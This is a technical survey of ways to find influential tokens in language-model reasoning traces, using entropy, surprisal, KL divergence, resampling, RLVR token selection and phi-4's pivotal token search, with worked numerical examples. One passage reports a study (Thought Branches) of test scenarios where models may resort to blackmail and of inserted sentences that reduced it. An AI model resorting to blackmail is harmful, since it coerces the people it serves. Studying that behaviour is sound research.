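# Finding influential tokens in a language model's output from token-level log-probabilities

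## What token probabilities measure, and what it means for a token to be influential

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one to add to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before their final answer, and this trace can be thousands of tokens long.

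Most tokens in a trace could have been different without changing the answer, but in a few places another token would have changed the text that followed. Researchers look for those places to find where the error behind a wrong answer began, or to check whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does next. Some also want to train on the tokens that matter, or shorten a trace by dropping the ones that don't. The model's own probabilities are the natural place to start, since the model computes them anyway. But a token's probability depends on the text before it, so showing that the token influences the text after it takes a further argument or an experiment.

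### From logits to log-probabilities

The last layer of the model outputs one real number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a number set by whoever runs the model. With three tokens at logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature concentrates probability on the top token, giving about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while doubling it from 1 to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the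 Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one text per prompt. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it gives a different text on most runs. A rollout is a continuation sampled from some point to the end. Resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same point, and the outcome distribution at that point is the share of rollouts that end in each possible answer. These shares depend on the sampling settings. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) drew 100 rollouts at each sentence with a temperature of 0.6, and a temperature of 1 would probably have given somewhat different shares.

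The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product becomes tiny as the string gets longer, so researchers use natural logarithms, which turn it into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to −0.05 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), 0.5 to −0.69, and 0.05 to −3.00. To score a finished string, a researcher feeds it to the model and reads off the probability of each token, without any sampling.

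### Four quantities in one example

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model who the current British head of state is. Suppose the model writes, "The current year is 2024, so the head of state is King Charles." The probabilities and percentages below are invented, and each year counts as one token. At the year's position, "2024" had a probability of 0.95 and "2021" had 0.05. After the comma, "so" and "thus" had 0.5 each. Rollouts that continue from "2024" end in King Charles 98% of the time and in Queen Elizabeth 2% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for rollouts from "2021". The choice between "so" and "thus" does not affect the answer.

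How expected a token was is its surprisal, the negative of its log-probability. How uncertain the model was at that position is the entropy, which averages the surprisal over every token that could have come next:

```
surprisal of token i = −ln p_i
entropy H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i
```

For the year, H = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20 nats. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, so it is the same whichever year the model writes. Surprisal depends on the token, and is 0.05 nats for "2024" and 3.00 for "2021". Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find in *Which Tokens Matter?* that high entropy and low token probability tend to occur together, but argue that neither is enough for choosing training tokens. They combine the two in a score, 1 + ln p / H, which is 0.74 for "2024" and about −14 for "2021".

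A token's surprisal and the entropy at its position don't depend on the text that follows. To measure the token's influence, a researcher has to change it and examine the effect on later text. The researcher can keep a later string fixed, usually the answer, and measure how much its log-probability changes, or let the model continue from each version and compare the continuations.

| Quantity | "so" (alternative: "thus") | "2024" (alternative: "2021") |
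|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the token | 0.69 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Entropy at the position | 0.69 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Fall in the log-probability of "King Charles" after the swap | 0 | 3.89 nats |
| Rollouts ending in King Charles, before and after the swap | 98% and 98% | 98% and 2% |

Anyone who ranked these two positions by entropy would pick the wrong one, and so would anyone who used a realistic entropy threshold. Wang and colleagues measured entropy at more than a million positions in text from the model Qwen3-8B and found that 20% of them were above 0.672 nats. Entropy is above that threshold at "so" but below it at "2024".

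Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) formalize this problem in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* by dividing the vocabulary into two groups, connectives and formatting in one and everything else, which they call content, in the other. Total entropy is then exactly the sum of three parts: uncertainty about which group the next token belongs to, about which connective or formatting token it is, and about which content token it is. In a pair of positions they construct, the one with higher total entropy has a content entropy of only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.34 nats at the other. Ranking by content entropy would also put "2024" above "so" in the example here. It would still overstate the influence of a position where "big" and "large" are equally likely, since both words are content but the choice between them presumably doesn't affect the answer.

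The two measures of influence can also disagree because a fixed string is only one wording of an answer. If swapping a token makes the model write "Charles III" instead of "King Charles", the log-probability of the fixed string "King Charles" falls even though the answer is the same. Rollouts avoid this problem if both wordings count as the same answer.

### Distances between distributions

Comparing two outcome distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are. Studies in this area mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, though total variation distance is easier to interpret.

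```
TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|
KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)
```

Suppose P gives two answers in 80% and 20% of rollouts, and Q gives them in 60% and 40%. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, the share of rollouts that would have to switch answers to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence from P to Q is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.092 nats. With P and Q exchanged, it is 0.105 nats, so the order matters. For the swap of "2024" and "2021", the total variation distance is 0.96 and the KL divergence is 3.74 nats.

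Both P and Q favour the same answer, so greedy decoding would show no change. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses a counterexample with the same KL value, 0.092 nats, to show that a positive divergence doesn't imply a different greedy output. But if the model gave its chosen token a probability of at least 0.9, and removing some context makes greedy decoding pick another token, the KL divergence at that step is at least 0.32 nats. This follows because KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance (Pinsker's inequality).

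KL is finite only if Q gives some probability to every outcome that has nonzero probability under P, a condition that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states with its definition. If P is estimated from one batch of 100 rollouts and Q from another, an answer that appears once in P's batch and never in Q's makes the raw estimate infinite, so researchers have to smooth the counts. Total variation avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

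A token's measured influence also depends on whether the distributions being compared are over full continuations or final answers. The same paper includes the standard result that processing two random variables in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Extracting the final answer from a full continuation is one such processing step. A token can therefore change much of the later wording without changing the distribution of answers, but its effect on the answers, measured by KL divergence, cannot exceed its effect on the full text.

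### Influence depends on the comparison

The table compared "2024" with one alternative, "2021". A researcher could instead compare it with the average over everything the model might have written there, weighted by probability. Before the year appears, the chance of ending in King Charles is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932. Writing "2024" raises it to 0.98, a total variation distance of 0.05. Writing "2021" lowers it to 0.02, a distance of 0.91. So "2024" is very influential compared with "2021" but has little influence compared with the average. A very probable token will always have little influence compared with the average, because the average consists mostly of that token's own outcomes. Bigelow and colleagues compute both kinds of distribution, one for each probable alternative and one for the weighted average, at every token of a response.

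Entropy limits the weighted average of influence at a position. If we measure the KL divergence from each token's outcome distribution to the average one, and weight these divergences by the tokens' probabilities, their sum is the mutual information between the token and the answer. This can't be larger than the entropy at the position. For the year, the mutual information is 0.15 nats and the entropy is 0.20; for the connective, they are 0 and 0.69. A position can therefore have high entropy but no influence on the answer. Even where entropy is low, a rare token can make a wrong answer much more likely when it does come up.

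Influence can also be measured by deleting tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts tokens as influential if removing them makes the model's generated text much less probable. Gradients approximate this effect with less computation than repeated removal. Deleting the year is a milder change than writing a wrong one, because the question still says "current". With the year blanked out, the model might give King Charles a probability of 0.85, a fall of 0.14 nats in log-probability, compared with 3.89 for the swap. Deletion also leaves a gap of a kind that rarely occurs in the model's usual input. Ferrando and colleagues list the resulting unnatural predictions among the method's known weaknesses.

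Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, compare deleting a token with swapping it for another. Their deletion score replaces one token with a meaningless padding token, keeps the rest of the reasoning, and measures the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after. For the swap, which serves as the reference, they substitute the second most probable token, let the model finish greedily, and call the original token causal if a correct solution becomes wrong. On 500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the deletion score recovered more of the causal tokens than entropy did at every cut-off. This is decent evidence that a deletion, which takes little compute, can stand in for a swap. The reference is rough, though, because it uses only one greedy continuation per token and inserts the second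 most probable token even where the model would almost never have written it.

The effect of inserted text depends on how plausible it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning in test scenarios where the models may resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces mostly changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail entirely. An insertion may therefore fail to change the outcome only because the sentence didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

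### Direct and total effects

In the example, the answer comes almost immediately after the year. Suppose the model had instead written, "The current year is 2024. Charles became king in 2022, so the head of state is King Charles." If we change "2024" to "2021" and keep the rest, the probability of the answer might fall only from 0.98 to 0.95, a drop of 0.03 nats in log-probability, because "Charles became king" is still in the text. If we instead cut everything after "2021" and let the model continue, it will rarely mention 2022, and most rollouts will end with Queen Elizabeth.

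The 0.03 nats are the token's direct effect on the answer, with all the later words held fixed. Rollouts measure the total effect, which also includes the effect through the text that the token leads to. "Direct" is used loosely here, because the network recomputes its internal states at every later token even when the words are fixed. Ferrando and colleagues use both terms more narrowly, for paths between components inside the network.

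Bogdan and colleagues measured both kinds of effect between sentences. They measured the total effect by resampling, and the direct effect by keeping the text fixed, blocking later tokens from attending to a sentence, and recording the KL divergence in the predictions for each later sentence. Over 20 traces, the mean rank correlation between the two measures was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where less text intervenes. They take this as support for both methods, which seems fair given how noisy resampling is, but the two measures can still easily disagree about a particular sentence.

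A method that measures only direct effects tends to give most of the credit to the last step before the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this in models that reason about images, where the intermediate reasoning tokens get most of the credit for the answer and the parts of the image they were based on get little. Scoring a longer string helps somewhat. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks tokens in the prompt and records the change in log-probability of the entire stored response, including the reasoning. Applied to the year, this kind of score would show that "Charles became king in 2022" is unlikely after "2021", but not what the model would have written instead.

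Rollouts can err in the opposite direction, making an important sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate an idea a few sentences after an experimenter removes it, and so still reach the same answer. The researchers therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace before comparing outcomes.

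## Entropy and the token's own probability as markers of decision points

Ranking tokens by entropy or surprisal takes almost no compute. The largest tests of such rankings come from training experiments, in which researchers train a model on only the high-entropy tokens and check whether it improves as much as it does when trained on all tokens.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

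In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates several responses to a question, often a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of better-than-average responses more probable and those of worse-than-average responses less probable.

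The size of the adjustment depends on the response's advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes it by comparing the response's reward R_i with the rewards of the whole group:

```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)
```

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a word like "so" gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, skips questions where the responses are all right or all wrong, because they provide no comparison. Both algorithms also use clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction.

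### Where entropy is high

Wang and colleagues measured entropy in Qwen3-8B's answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions. With two candidate tokens, one of them must then have a probability of at least 99.8%. The threshold for the 20% of positions with the highest entropy was 0.672 nats, which corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

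They then ranked the tokens that occurred more than 100 times by average entropy. "Wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "because" were near the top, along with words that introduce assumptions in mathematics, such as "suppose" and "define". The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. RLVR changed this pattern little. When they trained Qwen3-14B, 86.67% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy at the end of training had also been in the top 20% at the start.

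Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think reasoning can branch at them. The word list only partly supports this. A model that writes "wait" often changes direction, but "since" and "because" could usually replace each other without changing the answer.

They also tested the idea by using one temperature at positions above the threshold and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the output nonsensical. Some of this difference follows from how temperature changes probabilities. Where one token already has a probability of 99.9%, a lower temperature changes almost nothing. Where two candidates have probabilities of 99% and 1%, doubling the temperature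 raises the second to about 9%, which does harm because there are so many such positions. So the test is evidence that variety at the high-entropy positions helps collectively, but it doesn't show which positions matter.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with updates from all tokens and once with updates from only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. They averaged accuracy over 16 sampled responses to each test question.

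| Model and tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, all | 55.83% | 45.63% | 66.59% | 5,849 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, top 20% | 63.54% | 56.67% | 70.69% | 7,227 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B, all | 45.21% | 38.13% | 61.40% | 4,752 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B, top 20% | 50.42% | 42.92% | 64.39% | 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, all | 33.33% | 25.42% | 53.71% | 4,022 tokens |
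| Qwen3-8B, top 20% | 34.58% | 26.25% | 54.23% | 5,508 tokens |

The largest model gained the most, and the 8B model's gain is small enough to be noise. The 32B model trained on the top 20% also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although all its training problems were mathematical.

In the control runs, training Qwen3-8B on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy produced a much weaker model, while training on the highest-entropy 10%, 20% or 50% gave similar results. For the two larger models, the top 10% gave slightly worse results than the top 20%, and using all tokens gave clearly worse results. The choice of tokens therefore matters, since the bottom 80% contains four times as many tokens as the top 20% and still does worse.

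It is harder to explain why updating on the top 20% of tokens beats updating on all tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserves exploration (the variety of solutions the model tries during training), because overall entropy stayed higher in those runs. The responses also became longer, by more than half for the 14B model, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. A run on a random 20% of tokens would help separate the effect of choosing by entropy from the effect of updating on fewer tokens.

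There is little evidence from models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. Selecting tokens by entropy still helped, but the models trained with and without this selection both scored so low on AIME that they consider the result less convincing.

### Usefulness for training and influence on an answer

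These experiments measure how much a model learns from a group of tokens. A token's influence on a given answer is a different quantity, and a position with two candidate tokens is enough to show how the two are related. Let the first token have probability p, and let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of rollouts that end correctly after the first and second token. The overall success rate is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂. When training raises the first token's logit slightly, the success rate changes in proportion to

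```
p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)
```

The difference r₁ − r₂ is the influence of the choice. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at even odds and close to zero when one token is nearly certain, so it behaves much like entropy. In the head-of-state example, the product of the two is 0.25 × 0 = 0 for "so" and "thus", and 0.0475 × 0.96 = 0.046 for the two years. A third position, with even odds and success rates that differ by only 20 percentage points, would give 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050. Training would gain slightly more from this position than from the year, although swapping the year changes the success rate almost five times as much.

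So the 80/20 result could hold even if entropy and influence were unrelated. The model would still learn the most from high-entropy positions on average, because that is where training can change the probabilities. The result does suggest that some of these positions influence the answer, since there would be nothing to learn if no position did. But 20% of a 7,000-token response is 1,400 tokens, and probably only a small fraction of those made a difference to that response. The next section describes a measured example in which the improbable tokens are not the pivotal ones.

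### Comparing tokens from different answers

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to how much a token contributes to training. The contribution depends partly on the gradient of the token's log-probability, which records how the log-probability responds to a small change in each logit. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, derive its size for a written token i:

```
G = √( (1 − p_i)² + Σ_{j≠i} p_j² )
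```

The gradient's size, G, is 0.71 for "so", which has a probability of 0.5, and 0.07 for "2024", which has a probability of 0.95. They prove that log G divided by the logarithm of the entropy approaches 1 as the written token's probability approaches 1. This helps explain why high-entropy tokens in an answer also tend to have large gradients, which they observed in Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and code. The proof doesn't cover improbable tokens. If the model had written "2021" instead of "2024", the entropy would still have been 0.20 nats, but the gradient would have been 1.34, or 19 times as large.

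In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers. Some want to prioritize high-entropy positions in training, while others warn against letting low-probability tokens dominate the updates. The two recommendations concern partly different tokens, since "2021" is improbable at a low-entropy position.

The relation between entropy and gradient size breaks down when tokens come from different answers. In the actual update, the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient that includes the advantage and drops to zero when clipping applies. In the group with 4 correct responses out of 16, the coefficient is initially about three times as large for a correct response as for a wrong one. Two tokens with equal entropy can therefore contribute very different amounts. Lv, Zhang and Zhang use a score that takes this into account:

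```
GMTS score = | entropy × coefficient |
```

The table gives the average accuracy after DAPO training for the two ways of choosing the top 20% of tokens, on five mathematics benchmarks for the Math models and four programming benchmarks for the Coder models.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 20% by GMTS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.06% | 40.01% | 41.56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.47% | 48.81% | 50.14% |
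| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 45.74% | 44.71% | 46.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.20% | 54.76% | 55.50% |

The GMTS score did better than entropy in every row. Entropy selection did worse than using all tokens in three of the four, which fits the trend in Wang and colleagues' results, where smaller models benefited less. Most of the differences are around a point or two, and Lv, Zhang and Zhang used a single random seed, so the consistency across rows is more persuasive than any one row. They also report a gain of 1.85 points over entropy selection on Qwen3-8B, but that comparison is much weaker because they took the entropy result from Wang and colleagues, who allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens in training instead of 4,096.

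In one of Wang and colleagues' control runs, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised its average score from 13.03% to 35.81%, about four fifths of the gain from using all tokens. Some of this gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, but the result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the improvement.

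The usefulness of high-entropy tokens also seems to depend on the response around them. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that, once entropy has levelled off in training, learning efficiency correlates strongly with the high-entropy tokens in responses with low perplexity (low average surprisal), and that the tokens' location in the response also matters.

All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so the GMTS score ranks them almost exactly as entropy does, unless clipping or other terms in the coefficient affect the score. With that exception, GMTS is no better than entropy for finding the influential tokens in one particular answer.

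### TokenProbe and the case for probable tokens

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, read token probabilities in nearly the opposite way. Their method, TokenProbe, treats tokens with a high probability for their trace as the core of the reasoning, and the rest as mostly redundant exploration. It starts from each token's own log-probability ℓ_t and normalizes it within the response:

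```
NormLP_t = (ℓ_t − mean(ℓ)) / (std(ℓ) + ε)
```

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The TokenProbe value of a response is the share of its tokens with a positive NormLP. In a trace with a mean log-probability of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a token with a probability of 0.95 scores about 0.31, and one with a probability of 0.05 scores about −3.4. The highest possible score in that trace is 0.375, because a log-probability can't exceed 0. Positive scores are therefore common but small, while negative scores can be much larger in magnitude. For Qwen3-4B, the TokenProbe value was about 0.84 at the start of training.

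Zeng and colleagues studied five models on four sets of mathematics problems. TokenProbe was 3% to 20% higher in the final answer section than in the reasoning before it. Responses with higher TokenProbe also tended to be more accurate and shorter. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 31.4% higher and length 57% lower in the quarter of responses with the highest TokenProbe than in the quarter with the lowest. Question difficulty could explain much of this pattern, since models tend to be confident, brief and correct on easy problems.

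Zeng and colleagues' evidence about individual tokens comes from four uses of "Wait" in one trace. Two early ones, with NormLP scores of 0.47 and 0.22, led to corrections that they judged productive. They judged two later ones, with scores of −3.87 and −4.13, wasteful. The last one reopened a step the model had already confirmed and added about 700 tokens. Without resampling, it isn't clear what the model would have written in place of any of the four.

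They then used the score for training. A sliding window adds up the NormLP scores across the response, and the highest-scoring windows that don't overlap count as core. Training penalizes tokens outside these windows once the response exceeds a length limit. One version of this training cut Qwen3-8B's average response from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. However, the evaluation stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on AIME, so many of its responses were probably cut off. Zeng and colleagues mention this as one reason for the gain. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy fell by more than three points.

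Shorter responses after training don't show that the low-scoring tokens in the old responses were unnecessary, because the trained model writes different reasoning. A more direct test is to delete those tokens and train another model on what remains. Zeng and colleagues tried this kind of compression, and it failed. They found that useful self-corrections can also have low scores, so deleting them along with the detours left gaps in the reasoning. They also warn that repeated errors can be highly predictable, and that the relation between confidence and correctness can reverse after a change in training.

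Low-probability tokens can thus be useful or useless. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They find that some improbable tokens open new lines of reasoning, such as "wait" and "perhaps", while others don't belong in a mathematical solution, such as "cost" and "fine". Rewarding high entropy everywhere made the irrelevant words more frequent, and training collapsed sooner. The useful words had higher probabilities on average, so Huang and colleagues filter out any token whose probability is below 2% of the most probable token's. They then protect the remaining improbable tokens in responses with a negative advantage. The cut-off presumably removes some useful tokens as well.

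### What happens when the model can't write "wait"

Suppressing certain tokens during generation comes closer to measuring influence. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose the tokens using the model's hidden state, the internal vector from which it computes the next token. At each step they estimated how much information this vector shares with the model's representation of the correct answer. They counted a step as a peak if the estimate exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps, depending on the model.

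When Qian and colleagues converted the hidden states at the peaks into tokens, the most frequent included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call thinking tokens. These resemble Wang and colleagues' high-entropy words, although the peaks aren't computed from token probabilities, and finding them requires the correct answer. Qian and colleagues then set the probability of the thinking tokens to zero during generation. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. This comparison would be stronger evidence if the random tokens were equally common, because banning words that a model rarely uses can't have much effect. The ban also applies throughout the trace, so the experiment measures the combined influence of many occurrences.

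In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of tokens at the start of new paragraphs in traces that ended in right and wrong answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B), "Wait" had an average probability of 15.40% in correct traces and 25.75% in incorrect ones, while "Therefore" was more probable in correct traces. A word's association with correct answers can mislead, because these are differences between whole traces, and harder problems would produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers.

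The associations also vary between models. "The" was more probable in correct traces from R1-32B (5.02% compared with 3.14%) but in incorrect traces from QwQ-32B (8.54% compared with 5.49%). Both models probably started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The lists of words hardly changed across three sizes of the R1 model trained the same way, so Hwang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training. A list of important words from one model may therefore not apply to another.

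They then suppressed the words associated with correct answers, those associated with incorrect answers, or both sets. The third model in the table, s1.1-32B, learned to reason from only about 1,000 example traces. Accuracy is averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | No suppression | Words linked to correct answers | Words linked to incorrect answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
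| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

In the first two models, suppressing the words associated with wrong answers made the answers worse. This is probably because a model writes "wait" or "alternatively" when it is having trouble with a problem, and doing so sometimes helps it recover. For s1.1-32B, none of the three suppressions reduced accuracy.

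The same word can also serve different purposes at different points in a trace. Hwang and colleagues cut traces short at successive points, asked the model for its answer, and located the largest jump in the probability of the correct answer. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduced a new attempt; afterward, it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already reached. An early "wait" in R1-32B was about four times as likely as one in s1.1-32B to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability. Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational and say that establishing what a particular "wait" does would require intervening on that token.

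A correlation can still help choose among finished answers. On AIME 2024, Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem and used the difference between the two groups of words to discard the least promising 20%. This raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.3% with a simple majority vote to 70.0%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

### Biases of entropy and surprisal

Uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "so" or "thus", affects both entropy and the token's own probability. Papamichalis and Ruane's split between connectives and content removes only some of this effect.

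Surprisal also tends to fall towards the end of a sentence, because the earlier words usually leave fewer ways to continue. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, cite this as a known weakness of using surprisal to score importance. In mathematics, the last token of a line is often the result. In "12 + 30 = 42", the "42" is almost certain after "12 + 30 =", so its surprisal is close to zero even if every later step uses it.

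They also criticize token probability for depending only on the preceding text. Their method instead uses LLMLingua-2, a separate model that processes text in both directions and was trained on GPT-4's labels of which tokens are important. Its scores therefore reflect those labels, which again may not match the tokens that change the answer.

Ranking tokens by entropy reveals very little about the half of positions with entropy below 0.01 nats. In a 7,000-token trace, these are about 3,500 positions, and the model will write something other than its most likely token at only a handful of them. But the most likely token can itself be a mistake, such as a wrong exponent in a formula that the model writes with 99.9% probability. Correcting the exponent might change the final answer, but neither its entropy nor its surprisal would identify it as important. A second model that gets the formula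 right would give the wrong exponent a much lower log-probability.

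## Pivotal token search in the phi-4 report

Entropy and surprisal depend only on the text up to a token, so they can't show what the token led to. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) describes pivotal token search, a method that measures this by sampling. Microsoft Research released the method in December 2024 with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model. The method uses the success probability, which is the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given point. A token is pivotal if it raises or lowers this probability by at least a set threshold.

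### How the search works

The search needs a question with a checkable answer and one complete response. To estimate the success probability at some point in the response, it samples rollouts from there and counts how many are correct. A program compares mathematical answers with the known solution and runs tests on code. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the success probability before and after a segment, starting with the whole response.
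2. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, or the segment is a single token, leave the segment as it is.
3. Otherwise, split the segment at the midpoint of its cumulative log-probability and repeat from step 1 with each part.
4. At the end, keep the single tokens whose change reaches the threshold.

The midpoint in step 3 divides the segment's total surprisal in half, so it can be far from the middle of the text. If six tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.2 and 1.6 nats, the split comes after the fifth.

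This makes sense because a nearly certain token can't be pivotal. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model was to write it, so a token with probability p can change the success probability by at most 1 − p. To change it by 0.2, a token must have had a probability of at most 0.8, or a surprisal of at least 0.22 nats. Surprisal can therefore rule out most tokens, but it can't identify the pivotal ones among the rest.

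Splitting also saves a lot of sampling. If a 1,024-token response has one pivotal token, repeatedly halving the segment that contains it would isolate it in 10 steps, each needing only one new estimate. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled from nearly every position, which took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 responses.

Abdin and colleagues used only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. With a threshold of 0.2, this range also guarantees that the search makes at least one split. A finished response is either right or wrong, so its success probability is 1 or 0, which is at least 0.2 away from the starting value.

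### The cubic-roots example

Abdin and colleagues illustrate pivotal tokens with a solution that GPT-4o wrote at a temperature of 1. In the problem, the cubic equation x³ + 3x² + 4x − 11 = 0 has roots a, b and c. A second equation, x³ + rx² + sx + t = 0, has roots a + b, b + c and c + a, and the task is to find t. In a cubic of this form, t is the negative of the product of the roots. That product is −23, so t is 23.

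Abdin and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's success probability at 0.31 at the start. They estimated it again after every token, using 529 rollouts each time, and found that two tokens changed it by at least 0.2.

| Token written | Its probability | Its surprisal | Success before and after | Most probable token at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "negative" | 0.31 | 1.17 nats | 0.42 and 0.93 | "product" (0.66) |
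| "(a" | 0.12 | 2.12 nats | 0.95 and 0.71 | "t" (0.88) |

The first choice came in a sentence about what t corresponds to, where GPT-4o wrote "the negative of the product of the roots". The more probable wording, "the product", leaves out the change of sign. Since 0.42 is a weighted average, the alternatives to "negative" must have led to a correct answer only about 19% of the time.

GPT-4o then started a formula with "(a" and wrote the product (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) without a minus sign. If it had started with "t", it would probably have written "t = −(a + b)(b + c)(c + a)", which includes the sign. The alternatives to "(a" led to a correct answer about 98% of the time. In this response, GPT-4o restored the sign near the end and answered correctly.

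"(a" had almost twice the surprisal of "negative" but less than half the effect, and in the opposite direction. Surprisal is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that helps from one that harms. More than a dozen other tokens in the solution, including "deal", "important" and "known", had probabilities of 0.1 or less, and therefore surprisals of at least 2.30 nats, but none of them changed the success probability by as much as 0.2. A ranking by surprisal would put all of them above both pivotal tokens.

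Entropy does somewhat better on "negative", where two words were plausible. At "(a" it was only about 0.4 nats, because GPT-4o strongly favoured "t".

### Standard errors and the 0.2 threshold

Each success probability is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If the true value is p and there are n rollouts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
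```

The standard error of an estimated success probability is largest when the true probability is 0.5. A token's estimated effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger by a factor of up to √2. The table assumes a true success probability of 0.5 both before and after the token, so the token has no true effect.

| Rollouts per estimate | SE of one estimate | SE of the difference | Chance of a measured change of 0.2 or more |
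|---|---|---|---|
| 529 | 0.022 | 0.031 | close to 0 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.158 | 27% |
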